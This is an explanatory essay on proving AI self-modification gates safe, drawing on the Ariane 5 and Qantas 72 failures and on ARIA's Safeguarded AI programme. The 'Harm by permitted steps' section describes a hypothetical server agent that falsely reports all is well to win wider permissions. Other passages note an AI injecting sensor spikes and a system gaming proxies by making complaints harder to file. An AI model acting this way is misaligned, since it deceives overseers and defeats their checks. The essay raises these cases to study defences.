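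A gate can automatically approve a change to a specification only if the change makes the specification stricter. If the purchasing agent proposes to lower its spending limit from 500 to 400 dollars, the gate can approve the change because any program that obeys the new limit also obeys the old one. This isn't true of a 600-dollar limit, so the gate can't approve that change automatically, even if it would be useful. But a series of stricter limits could eventually reach zero and leave the agent unable to buy anything. People would then have to raise the limit, so the authority to loosen a specification has to remain with someone outside the system.

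## Where the specification or the picture of the world is wrong

A proof about a program takes as given the specification and a set of assumptions about the environment, such as the range of a sensor. Even a perfect checker will not find a mistake in either. The Airbus engineers Souyris and Delmas write that a proof that a program has no run-time errors is "obviously not a proof that this program is safe".

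A correct proof can fail to prevent an accident in three ways: an assumption about the environment may be false, the specification may miss the harm it was meant to prevent, or the proven property may be too weak to matter.

### An assumption from another rocket

The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996. After about 37 seconds it veered off course and broke up. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the inertial reference system, a unit that measures how the rocket is moving and which way it points. The unit's software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. The failure developed as follows:

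1. One routine calculated a "horizontal bias", which depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity, and converted it to a 16-bit integer. Such an integer cannot exceed 32,767.
2. Ariane 5 gains horizontal velocity faster than Ariane 4 did, so the number was too large and the conversion failed.
3. The specification told the unit to shut down its processor after any error of this kind. The backup unit ran the same software and had shut down one cycle earlier, for the same reason.
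4. The main computer mistook the failed unit's diagnostic data for flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from the airflow, which tore off its boosters.

The routine had no use after lift-off. It kept running for about 40 seconds because, on earlier Ariane rockets, this let the launch team quickly restart an interrupted countdown.

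A sound analyser's verdict on this code would have depended on the range its users declared. Here is a much simplified version, with invented numbers:

```
bias = 100 * horizontal_velocity
stored = to_16_bit(bias)
```

Suppose the velocity stays between 0 and 200 metres per second on Ariane 4 but can reach 500 on Ariane 5. With Ariane 4's range, `bias` lies in [0, 20,000], which fits, so the analyser approves the program. With Ariane 5's range, `bias` lies in [0, 50,000] and the analyser raises an alarm. The real calculation was more complicated, and an imprecise analyser might have raised a false alarm even for Ariane 4. But any sound analyser given a range that covered Ariane 5's trajectory, or no range at all, would have had to raise an alarm, because the error could happen.

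The engineers' own analysis had already flagged seven variables as at risk of such an error. They protected four and left three unprotected, including the horizontal bias, to keep the processor's workload below 80%. They reasoned that the three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check this, and the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification. The code did not record the engineers' reasons, so an outside reviewer had little chance of questioning them.

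Realistic tests would also have revealed the problem. The project had planned to include the real units in simulations of the whole flight but decided in 1992 to use software stand-ins. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board saw "a definite risk" in assuming that use on Ariane 4 had validated the equipment.

A gate that examines only changes to code would have had almost nothing to check here, since the important change was to the rocket. The important change can also be outside the code when someone moves an agent from a test system to a live one, or when a supplier changes the data that a tool returns. The gate should therefore store every assumption with the proof that uses it, and repeat the proof when the surroundings change. It can let an AI system widen an assumed range if the proof still succeeds, because a proof for readings from 0 to 12 also covers readings from 0 to 10. Narrowing a range needs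 evidence about the world, so people should approve it.

A false assumption about a range often shows up at run time as a value outside that range. A monitor can detect such values, but somebody has to choose a sensible response. Ariane 5's units detected the error at once and shut down, which would have been reasonable for a random hardware fault with a working backup. The Board suggests they could have kept supplying their best estimates instead. A fallback is of little use if it relies on the same false assumption as the system it replaces.

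### A rule that missed two spikes

On 7 October 2008 an Airbus A330, flying as Qantas flight 72 from Singapore to Perth, pitched nose-down at 37,000 feet and threw unbelted passengers against the ceiling. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) report *In-flight upset* (2011).

The aircraft had three units that reported its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls. One unit had begun to send brief false values, probably because it was attaching the label of one measurement to the value of another. The flight-control computers had rules for such cases, which ATSB describes in detail:

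- Normally they used the average of units 1 and 2, and limited how fast it could change.
- If either unit differed too much from the middle value of all three, they ignored the current readings and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
- If the difference lasted longer than a second, they rejected that unit for the rest of the flight.
- When the 1.2 seconds were over, they took the current average once, without comparing the units or limiting the change.

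These rules removed any single spike, but if one short spike started the 1.2-second period and another was present when it ended, the later spike got through. In ATSB's reconstruction of the first dive, unit 1 reported 50.6 degrees and unit 2 correctly reported 2.3 degrees, which averaged about 26. The computers treated values from −10 to 30 degrees as plausible, so they accepted this average, responded as if the aircraft were about to stall, and pushed its nose down.

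No step in this sequence is a run-time error, because averaging two numbers, comparing them and waiting 1.2 seconds all have defined results. The ATSB found the commands "consistent with the operational logic" of the system and attributed the flaw to the software of both the A330 and the A340. In 2003, Astrée had proved the A340's primary flight-control software free of run-time errors. If the version it analysed contained this algorithm, raising no alarm was the correct result.

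Redundancy did not help much either. Each computer had two channels that checked each other. Separate teams had written the channels' software, but from the same specification. During the dive, the channels disagreed because they had read the sensors at slightly different moments, and another computer took over. That computer used the same algorithm and commanded a second, milder dive less than three minutes later.

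The designers had meant the system to tolerate false data from one unit, but their rules missed a case. According to ATSB, Airbus has since redesigned the algorithm so that wrong data from any one unit does not affect it. An analyser could check a requirement like that. Suppose units 2 and 3 correctly report 2.3 degrees while unit 1 may report anything from −90 to 90. When the 1.2 seconds end, the average of units 1 and 2 can be anywhere from −43.85 to 46.15, so the analyser raises an alarm. If the computers used the middle value instead, the analyser could prove that the result is always 2.3, because two of the three readings are 2.3.

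The designers did not use the middle value because the sensors of units 2 and 3 sit close together on the right side of the aircraft, so air flowing in from one side could mislead both and make the computers reject the correct value. The proof for the middle value would therefore depend on at most one unit being wrong at a time, which could be false.

When a specification misses a harm, a system can cause that harm and still pass the check. People usually find out from an accident or a near miss. Peer reviews, a safety assessment, tests and simulations had all missed this flaw, and the ATSB knew of only one flight in more than 28 million flight hours on which it had caused a dive. That record is less reassuring for a gate on AI-proposed self-modifications, because a random fault rarely produces two spikes 1.2 seconds apart, but an AI system that could read the algorithm and control one input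 could produce them at any time.

Engineers can make such gaps less likely by specifying the result they want instead of the mechanism for achieving it. The requirement "no single unit can cause a dive" would have covered the pair of spikes that the mechanism "hold the last value for 1.2 seconds" did not. Their analysis can also allow for any behavior by the faulty part, as in the calculation above, so that nobody has to foresee each kind of fault.

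### Harm by permitted steps

The proof for the purchasing agent limits how much the agent spends but not what it buys, and proofs about permissions have the same gap. Suppose an agent looks after a company's servers. It may restart them and write a daily status report, but a manager must approve any new permission. When one server develops a fault, the agent restarts it every night and reports that all is well. It later asks for wider permissions, citing its good record, and the manager agrees. The agent has gained power by deceiving the manager, but every step was permitted and the gate's proof is still correct.

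Output ranges have the same weakness. A model whose credit scores provably lie between 0 and 1 can still give 0.9 to every applicant who will default.

Rechecking a proof will not reveal that its specification or its picture of the world is wrong. Before relying on a property, it helps to ask what the most harmful system with that property would do. A program proved free of run-time errors, such as division by zero, could still fly the aircraft into the ground. If the harm is unacceptable, the designers have to remove permissions or prove an additional property.

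In the server example, the specification could require the report to list every restart in the server's log. That requirement would have prevented this particular lie, and a program can check it exactly. But the agent could still bury the restarts among a thousand trivial entries. Whether a report is misleading depends on who reads it, so a proof that it isn't misleading would have to include a description of the reader.

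### Adding a model of the world

Some researchers want to extend proof in this direction. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a scheme with three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically what may happen after each of the AI system's outputs.
- A safety specification defines which of those outcomes are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

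Dalrymple and colleagues argue that developers of highly capable AI should have to show that their systems are safe, as makers of aircraft and nuclear plants do. They first point to the weakness of testing. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Testing could also miss a trigger that someone had planted in a model and made cryptographically hard to find. Other industries have moved from trial and error to theory. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

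In 2023, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed a related plan, which Dalrymple and colleagues summarise. The plan starts with hardware, because attackers have broken verified software by exploiting the physics of the chips it ran on. Simple sensors, memory devices and processors would each come with a physics-based proof that it meets its specification and reveals tampering. Larger systems would combine these parts and build on their proofs. Where possible, AI systems would replace neural networks with ordinary code, which they would either write or extract from a trained network. Early products might include a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, or AI chips that work only in one place or for a limited time.

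These early products avoid the hardest questions because their makers can state the forbidden result exactly, for example as a list of banned DNA sequences.

### Why "no harm" has no agreed formula

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that harm is hard to define. Theorists have proposed formal definitions, but these also need a formal account of causation. The word "harm" is also vague, and people disagree about borderline cases. One difficulty is deciding what to compare an outcome with. Suppose a drug cures a patient's infection but causes a rash, and another drug would have cured it without the rash. Giving the first drug counts as a benefit if the outcome is compared with no treatment, but as a harm if it is compared with the best alternative.

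Governments have not settled the matter either. The UK House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists ten gaps in AI regulation, and the first is "Define the harms and acceptable risks".

A designer could use a measurable substitute for harm, such as the number of complaints. But a substitute that usually tracks harm may stop doing so once a system optimises for it, for example by making complaints harder to file. A self-modifying system increases this risk because it can generate many changes and keep the ones that score best within the rules.

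Learning the specification from people's behaviour has a different problem. Someone who always takes the stairs may like exercise or fear lifts, and watching them take the stairs more often won't show which. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that even unlimited data of most kinds leaves the underlying preferences ambiguous, and that the learned specification is usually hard for people to inspect.

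They reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the system should aim for, so the difficulty is not unique to theirs. They also expect AI systems to help by criticising draft specifications and finding cases where two drafts give different results. Finding such cases is promising because people can judge a concrete case more easily than a formula. Using AI to write the specification is less promising so far. In the earlier tests on software bugs, Claude Opus 4.8 often failed to specify even a single bug fix correctly, though this is a far narrower task than specifying "do no harm".

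### Why people cannot have ranges as sensors do

People's behaviour is harder to bound than a sensor's output. A sensor delivers one number, within limits that its maker can state and that stay the same whatever the program does. People's possible actions do not fit on a scale, nobody designed them to a specification, and they change their behaviour in response to the system. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them. A million safe miles would then be weaker evidence that the next million will be safe.

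They suggest describing each person by a set of possible behaviours and requiring the system to be safe for every behaviour in the set. This is over-approximation again, and a larger set restricts the system more. Suppose a car's brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second, and a pedestrian stands 2 metres from its lane. The pedestrian might run at 3 metres per second and reach the lane in two-thirds of a second. In that time the car can slow by only 3.3 metres per second, so to be certain of stopping first, it must travel at no more than 12 kilometres per hour, even if it brakes instantly. If the engineers assume that pedestrians stay on the pavement, the car can go much faster, but the assumption is sometimes false.

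Pedestrians have a top speed, but there is no comparable limit on how a court, a bank's customers or an electorate can react, and an agent that can publish text may affect all of them. If the set of possible reactions includes everything people might do, some reaction to almost any message leads to harm, and the verifier has to return "don't know". If the set is small enough for a proof, someone has to defend the claim that people will never do anything outside it. Dalrymple and colleagues propose using strict models for the engineered parts of a system and weaker ones for its social surroundings. That is sensible, but the weaker models then limit any guarantee that depends on how people react.

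### Whether the world is too complicated

Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 essay that proofs will not give strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. One of Dickson's reasons is that proofs work on symbols with complete rules, which physics, chemistry and biology lack. Dalrymple and colleagues had answered this kind of objection a few months earlier, arguing that today's physics is very accurate within certain limits and that a specification can require the system to stay inside them.

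Dickson also argued that, even with complete rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues partly agree. They acknowledge that a perfect theory of physics would not show whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells. People would have to infer those facts from data and allow for error.

To the broader objection that the world is too complex to model, Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies. Their first is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least

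(1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>.

If ε is one in a million, a guarantee for 10,000 steps is 99% reliable, but if ε is one in ten thousand, it is only 37% reliable. An agent may take 10,000 steps in a day, so the guarantee's reliability depends heavily on a very small number that somebody has to estimate, because it can't be derived from the proof.

They also argue that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that accurate world models must then be possible. This is less convincing, because a model could easily be accurate enough to plan a fraud but not to support a safety guarantee. A system that plans a fraud has to predict only one chain of events and can adjust the plan as it goes, whereas a guarantee has to cover every chain of events the system might start.

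They also reply that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. This is an advantage, although an explicit assumption can still be false. Ariane 5's engineers relied on an assumption that outside reviewers could hardly find, and a written range with a named source would have been much easier to challenge.

In complicated surroundings, the world model would probably be machine-learned. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, surveys 163 works and warns that accurate predictions alone do not make a world model safe, since errors can lead to unsafe decisions and persist through later updates. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn both a predictive model and a simpler symbolic one that a verifier can analyse, and cites earlier work that measures the error between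 the two. If a self-modifying system maintains its own world model, its gate should treat updates to that model like changes to a sensor's range. It should require outside evidence for an update that rules out behaviours, but not for one that only adds them, since that can only make proofs harder.

Engineers can also check a world model while the system runs. In Dalrymple and colleagues' example of a self-driving car, monitors test whether the model's assumptions still hold. If any fails, a backup that relies on weaker assumptions takes over, much as in the Simplex architecture. This helps with assumptions that a sensor can test, such as the weather or the state of the road, but a monitor cannot so easily detect that someone has started to believe a false report.

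### What ARIA's programme has changed

The largest test of these ideas described here is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 under Dalrymple's direction and aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy grids under mathematical guarantees. It also aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

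Both aims have changed. In November 2025 ARIA cancelled an £18 million plan to fund a dedicated machine-learning team. Dalrymple writes in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA redirected the money to tools for writing and checking formal models. It then dropped the second phase of its work on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

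Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out the new plan in May 2026. She writes in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks, not to the difficulty of modelling the world, but it also moves the programme towards problems that are easier to specify. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for connections between places such as power stations and water systems, and people can define which messages a firewall should let through.

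By late 2026 the programme had produced more groundwork than finished systems. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists theory projects, some complete and others still running, that together are meant to define languages for world models, specifications and proofs. A team working on pharmaceutical supply chains had interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of the processes and chosen promising uses, and was working with companies to build and test them.

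In cybersecurity, ARIA offered teams £2.5 million to £3.5 million each to build verified components, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, and planned to pay a separate team to attack those components. That call closed on 1 July 2026, and ARIA has not yet announced the winners. It has since opened a rolling call in which teams work in eight-week cycles and must state the threats and assumptions behind each proof.

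Ammann expects that, as AI systems take over the search for proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Part of the programme therefore develops ways for people to examine the specs and assumptions, for example by showing them edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. The programme also funds work on how people affected by a system could help decide which risks are acceptable. It is due to end in late 2027, and one open question Ammann still lists is how far it can extend these methods from cybersecurity to other kinds of engineering and decision-making.
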